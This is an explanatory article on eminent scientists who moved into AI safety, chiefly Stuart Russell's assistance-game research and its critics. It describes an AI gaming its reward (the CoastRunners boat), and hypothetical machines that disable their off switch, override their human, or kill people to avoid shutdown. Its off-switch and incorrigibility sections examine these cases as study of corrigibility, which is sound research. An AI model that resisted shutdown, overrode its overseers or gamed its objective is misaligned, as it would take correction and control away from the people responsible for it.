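# Senior Scientists Who Turned to AI Safety

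## What it means for a senior scientist to turn to AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Until about 2014 very few people worked on it, and hardly any of them had first made a name in another science. Since then several eminent scientists have taken it up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on the neural networks that underlie today's AI. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in July 2026 and turned to AI safety that summer.

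A senior entrant is a scientist who takes up AI safety after establishing a reputation in other work. Russell, Bengio and Hinton established theirs in AI itself, which they had spent decades trying to make more capable. The term excludes experienced engineers or civil servants who change careers, and people whose reputation came from safety work.

### Alignment, existential risk and a boat that would not race

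Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what people want. Nobody can write down everything people want, so designers give the system a goal they can measure and hope that pursuing it will produce what people want, which it often doesn't. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers rewarded the program for points, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, hitting them repeatedly while the boat caught fire and crashed into others. It did not finish the course, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

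That program worked properly and got what its designers had rewarded, but they had rewarded the wrong thing. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had imagined the same mistake on a much larger scale years before. *The misfit prodigy*, an account of Bostrom's career, retells his thought experiment, in which people ask an AI system that can improve itself to raise a paperclip factory's output, and it ends up turning the earth and then parts of space into paperclip plants. In a profile published online by the Oxford Martin School, Bostrom explained that a very intelligent machine with this goal could predict that people will want to switch it off once they have enough paperclips. Being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to get rid of the people first, even without any malice towards them.

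The boat and the paperclip machine are both agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals rather than only answering questions. The boat could do no damage outside its game. Bostrom's worry applies only to a machine that can also act on the wider world and plan around anyone who might correct it.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. AI is one possible source among several, and Bostrom's list also included asteroids and engineered plagues. Plenty of AI safety work concerns lesser harms. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, separates deliberate misuse, such as turning AI into a weapon or a tool of social control, from accidents, such as creating a very powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's. Alignment mostly addresses accidents,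 because an agent that faithfully did what its owner wanted could still serve a dictator.

### The field before 2014

The idea of a machine that designs better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion", goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Organised work on what to do about it came much later and stayed tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) attributes almost all of the 2014 work to two organisations, which spent $1.75 million between them. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, which mostly studied strategic questions about humanity's long-term prospects. The other was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which had a technical research agenda, meaning a stated problem and a proposed way to solve it that others can work on. MIRI's agenda gave little attention to deep learning,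 the training of many-layered neural networks, which is how companies build nearly all advanced AI today.

Around the time of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made an offhand guess that perhaps six people in the world were working on how to control a superintelligent machine. The funding figures are incomplete, because they cover only organisations that explicitly set out to reduce existential risk from such machines. They leave out computer scientists who worked on, for example, proving that a program meets its specification, though some of that work may have been relevant. Even if the true number was several times Bostrom's guess, it was at most a few dozen people.

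In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site the organisers chose partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the group was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested outreach to explain to the public that such outcomes were unlikely.

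Part of the reason was the state of the technology. The biologists of 1975 had just learned to modify genetic material and had paused their experiments. AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing, and it is hard to fear losing control of systems that barely work. The panel also wanted to turn attention back to nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. The reference entry *AGI skepticism* cites a similar view from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who held that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures.

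The source of the warnings also put researchers off. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and struck the panel as alarmist. Bostrom, who was among those giving warnings, told his interviewer that a "crackpot factor" had kept academics away for a long time. This reason has nothing to do with whether the warnings were right, and it reinforces itself, since respectable researchers avoid a field that looks disreputable and their absence keeps it looking that way.

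The panel was not completely dismissive. It agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study it. It was also a selected group of experts rather than a poll. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post listing prominent researchers who took the danger seriously, argues that some leaders of the field had raised it from the beginning. A few distinguished people were worried, though the profession as a whole was not.

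In his slides, Selman dates a change of mood to about five years after the panel and gives machine perception as the main cause. For half a century, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply sight and hearing, but nothing had. Then neural networks, whose core idea dated from the 1980s, began to recognise images and speech once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. This gave all the older techniques something to work on. Few researchers had predicted it, and many had given up on neural networks. Selman also noted that those who now thought human-level AI was approaching did not agree on what to do. The biologists could physically contain their experiments, but AI researchers had no equivalent, and some of the underlying technology, such as face recognition, was already in use.

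The field then grew quickly from a tiny base. AI Impacts estimates that spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, to about $6.6 million across more than 50 organisations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research. One more full-time researcher was a visible addition when Russell and Tegmark arrived, but by 2026 would have increased the workforce by only about a thousandth. If a senior entrant matters now, it must be for something other than the hours they work.

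### What an established scientist can bring

Standing, the readiness of other people to take a claim seriously because of who makes it, comes first, given the crackpot factor. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* lists the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who echoed the warning in Bostrom's book or recommended it. The obvious objection was that none of the people sounding the alarm were AI researchers. The Slate Star Codex post quotes this objection and answers it with a list of only the most prestigious researchers it could find, such as full professors with highly cited papers. Both sides treated rank within AI as what mattered.

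Russell, Bengio and Hinton have the standing to answer the retort, but Tegmark and Tsimerman do not, at least not directly. A reputation in cosmology or number theory is evidence of unusual ability, but weak evidence of understanding AI systems. However, according to the New Yorker profile, the people who call AI no problem tend to work in AI, which may reflect either expertise or self-interest. If it reflects self-interest, an outsider's judgement has some value of its own, and a warning from an insider made famous by the technology is more persuasive still, because it goes against their interest.

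The money senior scientists bring to AI safety comes more from funders who trust them with it than from their own wealth. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reported that the institute where Tsimerman became scientific director began with $10 million from Coefficient Giving, long the largest philanthropic funder in AI safety and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. That grant is more than five times what the whole field spent in 2014, by AI Impacts' count. It is unclear how much of the grant was due to the Fields Medal, because the field had far more money by then.

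A professor also brings students, and has colleagues who will respond to an invitation. Doctoral students tend to work on what their supervisor knows and has grants for, so one professor who changes subject can redirect a whole group and train new researchers for years. The young field was short of such professors, and in 2017 AI Impacts called for more principal investigators, the senior researchers who run academic groups, to advance the field's newer research agendas. Money alone could not fix the shortage quickly, because becoming a principal investigator takes a decade or more.

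The last resource is technical ideas, which are the hardest to judge. A newcomer may bring methods that the field lacks, or notice a problem that others overlook because they are used to it. The newcomer may also reinvent existing work, or choose a problem because it suits their old methods. Adoption by independent researchers is a sign that an idea is valuable, but the newcomer's prizes are not.

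### Four forms of the move

New research on AI safety is the contribution closest to what these scientists did before. They keep their professorships and change the problem they study. This research is slow, but it produces results that others can test, extend or refute.

Senior scientists can warn publicly about AI through interviews, open letters and testimony to governments. Hinton is the clearest example. These warnings can have an effect within weeks, and they need no new results because they rely on the scientist's existing standing. They do not by themselves make any system safer.

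Founding an institution is a form of field-building, the deliberate work of bringing people, money and standing into a research field. An institute can employ people whose ideas differ from the founder's, and it can continue after the founder loses interest. It also takes up the time of a founder whose rarest skill was presumably research rather than administration.

Joining a lab means working at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Scientists join for access to unreleased models, computing power and the engineers who make the decisions. In return, the company gains some control over what they can publish, and outsiders may take a famous scientist's presence as an endorsement. Hinton instead left Google so that he could speak freely.

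Most of the five have turned to AI safety in more than one way. Russell has done research, warned the public and founded a centre. Tsimerman chose to join a lab in July 2026. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reported that by September he had also co-founded an institute with no ties to any company.

### The moves from 2013 to 2026

| Date | Scientist | Age | Earlier achievement | The move |
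|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stuart Russell | about 51 | *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), the standard textbook, with Peter Norvig | Begins to warn in public talks about the consequences of success in AI; founds a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 |
| 2014 | Max Tegmark | about 47 | Methods for measuring the universe from maps of galaxies and of the cosmic background radiation | Co-founds the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks |
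| March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio | 59 | Deep learning; Turing Award for 2018 | Signs an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems; launches the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | 75 | Neural networks and the standard method of training them; Turing Award for 2018 | Leaves Google and warns publicly of the dangers |
| July 2026 | Jacob Tsimerman | 38 | A central part in proving the André–Oort conjecture; Fields Medal | Announces a move to OpenAI to work on safety; co-founds the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September |

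The dates mark public steps, since a change of mind can rarely be dated. Bengio's date is the most debatable. AI safety became the main focus of Bengio's public life in 2023, but an earlier date would also be reasonable. In February 2017, six years before the open letter, AI Impacts already expected a "forthcoming center" of Bengio's to host technical safety research.

Tsimerman is unusually young for this group. The Harvard Society of Fellows, in *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026), noted that the medal goes only to mathematicians under 40 and rewards the promise of future work as well as past results. Tsimerman's past results include work on the André–Oort conjecture, which had occupied mathematicians for decades. It says, roughly, that when certain special points turn up in large numbers inside a geometric space, a larger hidden structure accounts for them.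 According to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*, Tsimerman was also the youngest person ever to become a full professor in its mathematics department, and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2025. Tsimerman is an established scientist but still in mid-career, 15 years past a doctorate. Hinton was almost twice as old when leaving Google, and had long since finished the work that made Hinton's reputation. Tsimerman may be setting aside decades of future mathematics, and has decades in which the new work could succeed or fail.

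## Stuart Russell: from the standard AI textbook to a safety research centre

Stuart Russell wrote chess programs as a London schoolboy in the 1970s and was a professor at Berkeley by the mid-1980s. Around then he read *Small World*, a novel by David Lodge in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The panellists are dismayed because they have thought mostly about winning the argument. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalls thinking that the leaders of AI faced much the same question. They had always wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but had hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded.

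Russell and Peter Norvig closed the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which pointed to good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" on the long-term effects of AI. It left him with the impression that most of his colleagues were not interested, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). When the textbook's third edition came out in 2010, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but few of them were mainstream AI researchers. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity.

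He does not trace this conviction to any single event. The GiveWell interview is the best evidence of his reasons because it took place only months afterwards, whereas the book came six years later. In the interview, Russell said that progress had sped up in many parts of AI and that companies could earn billions from small improvements, so the case for putting off the question was weaker than five or ten years earlier. He had worried about it since the 1980s, but success now looked more likely.

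### Going public

Russell first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, before an audience of mostly retired non-scientists. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future: a catastrophe that kills everyone, a cure for ageing, faster-than-light travel, a visit from a superior alien civilisation, and the invention of superintelligent AI. He chose superintelligent AI because it could help people avoid the catastrophe and achieve the cure and the space travel, if those were possible. He then asked the audience to imagine aliens sending word that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. The world would be in uproar, he said, but it had barely reacted to the prospect of superintelligent AI.

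The following April a radio network asked him about *Transcendence*, a new film about a superintelligent machine. Russell hadn't seen it, so he took a taxi from Boston's airport to the nearest cinema showing it. In the film, anti-AI activists shoot a Berkeley professor of AI. On 19 April 2014 the Huffington Post published a review of the film by Russell and three physicists, Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only one of the four who worked in AI. The review repeated his line from Dulwich that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history. Russell writes that from then on he was publicly committed to the view that his own field posed a potential risk to his own species.

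Russell's fullest early statement of the argument was a reply to a sceptic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose essay the website Edge published in November 2014 with an invitation to comment. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) compared the fear of a machine takeover to a religion that expects a supreme being and then an end of days. He thought the real danger lay in devices that act on the physical world. If cheap drones could assassinate people, it would hardly matter whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them.

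Russell called his comment "Of Myths and Moonshine" because the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine in September 1933. Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that any particular breakthrough is near, as Russell conceded. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which he advised, publicised the comment in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) and quoted the standard he set instead, "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That standard is low, and it only makes sense if the possible loss is enormous.

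Russell argued that machines are getting better at making decisions, where a good decision is one that scores highly on a utility function, the designer's numerical measure of how desirable each outcome is. That function may not match what humanity values. Whatever the function, a capable enough system will resist being switched off, as Bostrom's paperclip machine would, and try to acquire resources. This argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious, which answers much of the comparison with religion.

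Russell added a point from the mathematics of optimisation. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the other *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalise those values, so the system will choose an extreme one if it allows even a tiny gain in something the objective does count. For example, a self-driving car whose objective covered journey time and collisions but not passenger comfort would brake and swerve violently whenever that saved time. This doesn't happen to every omitted variable, because some have no effect, even indirectly, on what the objective counts. But a machine that acts in the real world affects a great many things that people care about, and its designers will have written down only some of them.

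Lanier's point about devices is harder to dismiss. In his comment, Russell answers it only in passing, saying that a system on the internet could already act through billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. If so, banning assassination drones would remove only one of the many ways it could act.

### The standard model

In *Human Compatible*, Russell called this mistake the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. AI took this model from a very old idea that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Other fields follow the same pattern. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists maximise utility or profit.

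Nobody can reliably make the objective match what people want, which was the problem with the CoastRunners boat. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960, after a checkers program learned to beat the man who wrote it. While AI systems stayed in the laboratory, a badly chosen objective did little harm because, as the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains, researchers could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. That doesn't work once the system is out in the world, and the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective. Progress in AI under the standard model therefore makes the problem worse, which is why Russell rejects the assumption that more intelligence is always better.

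His present-day example is social media. An algorithm designed to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change what they like, and people with more extreme views are easier to predict. Russell blames this, with some help from humans, for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a large claim, but the example doesn't depend on it, because the algorithm fails in the same way as the boat, in a system that reaches billions of people.

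Russell argues that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, accept correction and let people switch it off. He and his colleagues at Berkeley had been developing a mathematical model of this idea, called the assistance game, since 2016.

The fourth edition brought this critique to students. The third had mentioned that various scholars had discussed existential risk. In the opening chapter of the fourth, Russell and Norvig themselves say that the standard model is probably wrong in the long run. They give the example that even in chess, where the objective looks harmless, a machine able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make distracting noises. Neither would be a malfunction if winning were its only objective.

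The revision did not go much further than that. *Artificial Intelligence* concedes that almost all the technical material in the new edition follows the standard model, because nearly all AI research has done so. The exceptions are some early results on assistance games, the off switch and learning preferences from behaviour, and a discussion of why human preferences are so hard to work out. Russell and Norvig had little alternative, because no body of methods yet existed to replace the one they were criticising.

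### How much of the earlier work carried over

Much of Russell's new research grew out of his earlier work. In 1998, 15 years before he began warning about AI, he developed inverse reinforcement learning, which he later refined with Andrew Ng. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, such as the score in a game, and learns how to behave. In the inverse version, the system observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person is pursuing.

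According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell joined a choir while on sabbatical in Paris in 2014. He was learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the metro when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the overall quality of human experience. That left open how a machine could know what makes human experience good. A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he talked with Nick Bostrom about inverse reinforcement learning and saw that it could supply part of the answer.

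In Russell's account, the goal came before the method, but he gave that account about six years after the event, and a scientist with a favourite method may see every problem as a case for it. The GiveWell interview of February 2014 gives his account some support, because he was already worried then and had no solution. He thought that teaching a machine through rewards would run into the same difficulty as writing out its values by hand, and that the main obstacle to research was the lack of a technical framework. He suggested shutting about a dozen researchers away for a week or two to devise one.

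In his early work on rationality, Russell concluded that nobody can be fully rational, because nobody can compute the consequences of an action trillions of steps ahead. People get by with vague long-term goals and give most of their attention to what is in front of them. This later became a problem for his safety research, because a machine that infers preferences from behaviour has to work backwards from choices that are often mistakes. Russell told Quanta Magazine that this was one of two major challenges for his approach, the other being that people's preferences change.

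Russell also kept his preference for systems built on logic and probability. In *If We Succeed*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Russell (2022) predicted that AI would return to such systems over the coming decade rather than rely on deep learning alone. He thought it too optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. Almost half of that decade has passed, and the most capable systems are still large neural networks. This doesn't affect his argument about objectives, which was never a forecast that dangerous AI was close. But it does matter for his remedy, because a neural network has no obvious place to record its uncertainty about human preferences. Yoshua Bengio told Quanta Magazine that deep learning could achieve what Russell wanted, but only with more research.

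### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016, mainly with a grant from Open Philanthropy. It was set up to work on value alignment, meaning methods for machines to learn what a person really wants instead of relying on what someone programmed at the start. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) lists the topics the funder had in mind, including how to learn values from text, from video and from watching people, and how to handle objectives that contain terms nobody can fully define, such as "health" and "death".

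Russell's co-investigators and collaborators were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Selman had co-chaired the 2009 panel that was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control.

CHAI worked much like other academic groups, with professors and students writing papers together. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, which runs to 2018, lists a paper on the off switch in November 2016 and one on whether robots should be obedient in May 2017. That month the centre also held its first annual workshop, which aimed to turn the whole field towards provably beneficial systems. In March 2018 it made Andrew Critch its first research scientist. Critch came from MIRI, so the centre was drawing on the small, older field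 of AI safety as well as on university departments. A month later the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of new research that had begun as emails within CHAI, opened to the public.

The centre still exists. Its website in 2026, including CHAI's *News*, has pages for publications, newsletters and people who want to join, but the only progress report in its menu covers May 2022 to May 2023. Russell is now professor emeritus at Berkeley and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme, where he is a senior fellow. Emeritus professors usually take on few new doctoral students, so his colleagues will probably do more of the training.

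### Regulation, and whether the textbook made the subject respectable

In a 2014 Edge comment, Russell wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change their own goals and treat alignment as part of AI, just as containment is part of nuclear fusion research. By September 2026 he was calling regulation key to avoiding "catastrophe", in International Business Times' *AI Companies Are Warning About Frontier Development* (2026), where he also said that people should take the warnings of top AI executives seriously. The two positions are compatible, since a government can regulate companies that build frontier systems without regulating basic research, but his emphasis has moved a long way from persuading colleagues towards supporting regulation.

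Admirers sometimes credit Russell's authority as a textbook author with making AI risk a respectable subject in universities, and there is some evidence for this. In the GiveWell interview, he said that the worry was associated with science fiction and with a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials, and that AI experts sometimes took it for an attack by technophobes. Neither description fit Russell, whose textbook they taught from. Conn reported that when Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, it said it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on these risks. Seven other professors then lent their names to the centre. People already working on alignment also valued the research. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had greatly clarified the field's aims.

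But Russell had the same authority in 1995 and 2010, when earlier editions of his textbook raised the question and the mainstream took little notice. Deep learning's sudden success came between those editions and the later concern. Even *Science*'s profile *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, which presented him as a researcher now speaking up, attributed the new concern to breakthroughs in machine learning and greater computing power. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for human-compatible AI* (2016) said an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field, but this was a funder's hope at the outset, not a finding.

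Most likely, progress in AI made the worry plausible, and Russell's standing then made it easier for professors and students to work on it inside a university. There is weaker evidence that he changed what the rest of the profession thinks about. A lecturer can teach nearly all the technical chapters in the fourth edition of his textbook without mentioning alignment. In 2022, 27 years after the first edition, Russell wrote that the AI literature seldom considered what happens if the field succeeds.

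## Assistance games: Russell's proposal and the objections to it

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles for designing a machine to replace the standard model, and he restates them in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. First, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. Second, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Third, its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

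The first principle gives the machine no goals of its own, not even staying switched on. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell compared it with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell considers that law unnecessary because a machine that serves people already has a reason to stay in working order while it is useful to them. The second principle gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Under the third principle, the machine looks for answers in human behaviour, which includes anything a person does, such as speaking, making coffee or reaching for the off switch.

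### Two players and one reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) put the idea into mathematical form three years before the book. It starts from two faults in inverse reinforcement learning, Russell's older method of inferring what people want from what they do. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the person's reward. The second is that the method assumes people behave as though nobody were watching. A person can teach the robot better by explaining the steps, showing it where the spare supplies are and letting it try, even if the first results are undrinkable, than by just making coffee efficiently.

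A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. It also has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each pair of actions, and a reward function with a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The game starts with θ and a first state drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. In each round, the players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

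Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, though nobody programs in either behaviour. In one example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially considers every balance between the two equally likely. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips, without knowing how slight it was, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore loses 0.04 in the first round but gains 3.2 in the second.

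### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this model to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to permit it or press the switch; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human permits the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, although nobody has told it to value the switch.

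Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision is free information about the action's value, and free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker. The argument holds only if the decision depends on that value. If people pressed off switches at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

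If the first probability is instead 0.99 and the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 20, or about 9.4. The robot overrides the human because the human would mistakenly block a good action much more often than they would stop a bad one.

| Probability that the action is good | Human error rate | Act at once | Switch itself off | Wait for the human | Best choice |
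|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 0% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | Wait |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 | Act |

At a probability of 0.99, the robot stops deferring once the human is wrong more than about 2% of the time. At 0.6, the human can be wrong about 43% of the time before the robot does better by switching itself off.

A robot is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. Designers also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because such a robot would be useless. In the researchers' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

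So the safety of the design depends on the robot's probabilities being roughly accurate. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 when the true probability is 0.6, it acts and loses 2 on average, whereas waiting for the same fallible human would have gained 5.3.

### Mistakes in the machine's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a set of small games around this weakness, with support from MIRI. "Corrigible" describes a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. In Carey's first game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half. The human knows which case holds. One machine in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it computes +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human tells it and however much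 it learns about the human's preferences. It therefore causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human's average payoff is negative under any strategy.

Adding a shutdown button changes nothing, because the faulty machine has no incentive to obey it. The off-switch game's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply because it requires the machine to have correct beliefs about the reward. If engineers instead hard-code the machine to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the machine can find a way to avoid the button. Carey also tried rewarding the machine for shutting down. A large reward makes machines without the fault shut down too, and a reward that exactly matches what the machine would otherwise have received works only if avoiding the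 button carries some penalty.

CHAI had proposed one safeguard in its 2017 paper on whether robots should be obedient. The machine follows orders for a fixed period and checks whether its model of the human predicts them. If the model fails, the machine obeys from then on. Carey replied that a machine might treat two different actions as one, predict the human's orders perfectly and still carry out the wrong action. The check will not reveal this error, even if the action the machine never performs is shutting down.

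Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thought such a system could feasibly be described within Russell's framework, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone, not to the rest of the proposal. The objection seems to have been accepted. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, cites Carey for the point that a machine can still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

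### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI raised an objection that applies even if the robot is programmed correctly. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human knows something the robot doesn't. But the robot could also learn it from watching people. Once the robot has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

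The earlier example shows the incentive. If the action has a 0.6 probability of being good and the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 5.3. Disabling the switch, studying the human until the robot knows whether the action is good, and acting only if it is would be worth 6, minus whatever the robot loses by studying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation. In their model, the robot's only source of information is whether the human presses the switch, and they wrote that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

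In this example the human is better off too, because the robot has learned the truth, but a robot that settles on something false is dangerous. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that printed an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, describes a hypothetical machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it asks people, who say red. It then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

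Russell replied that such a machine could exist only if its designers gave it a prior (starting probabilities) that ruled out every human preference except one for paperclips in one of a few colours. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the machine would announce it and let people object, unless it already knew what they would say. He saw no problem with observing if it were guaranteed to be harmless.

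Yudkowsky answered that a machine would stop investigating human values long before it was certain of them, once more evidence was no longer worth the effort of gathering it. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. Even a slightly wrong rule would produce a machine that didn't let people switch it off, although they would never need to if the rule were perfect.

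According to the blog post, the two men disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and Russell's answer on this point is incomplete. A prior that excludes nothing is easy to describe, but as Carey pointed out, no computer can reason over every possible value function, so real systems will use approximations that leave some out. Russell also argued that a machine with a slightly wrong objective would serve people far better than their own efforts if it still delivered 99.9% of the achievable benefit. It would, but his 2014 argument about omitted variables implies that a slightly wrong objective may deliver far less than that.

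### Reading preferences from people who make mistakes

What a machine learns about people's preferences depends on how it interprets their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a standard simplification in which people's choices are partly random and they err less often when more is at stake. But real mistakes are often systematic, and people sometimes get the most important decisions wrong. A machine designed to account only for random mistakes may treat a consistent one as a preference.

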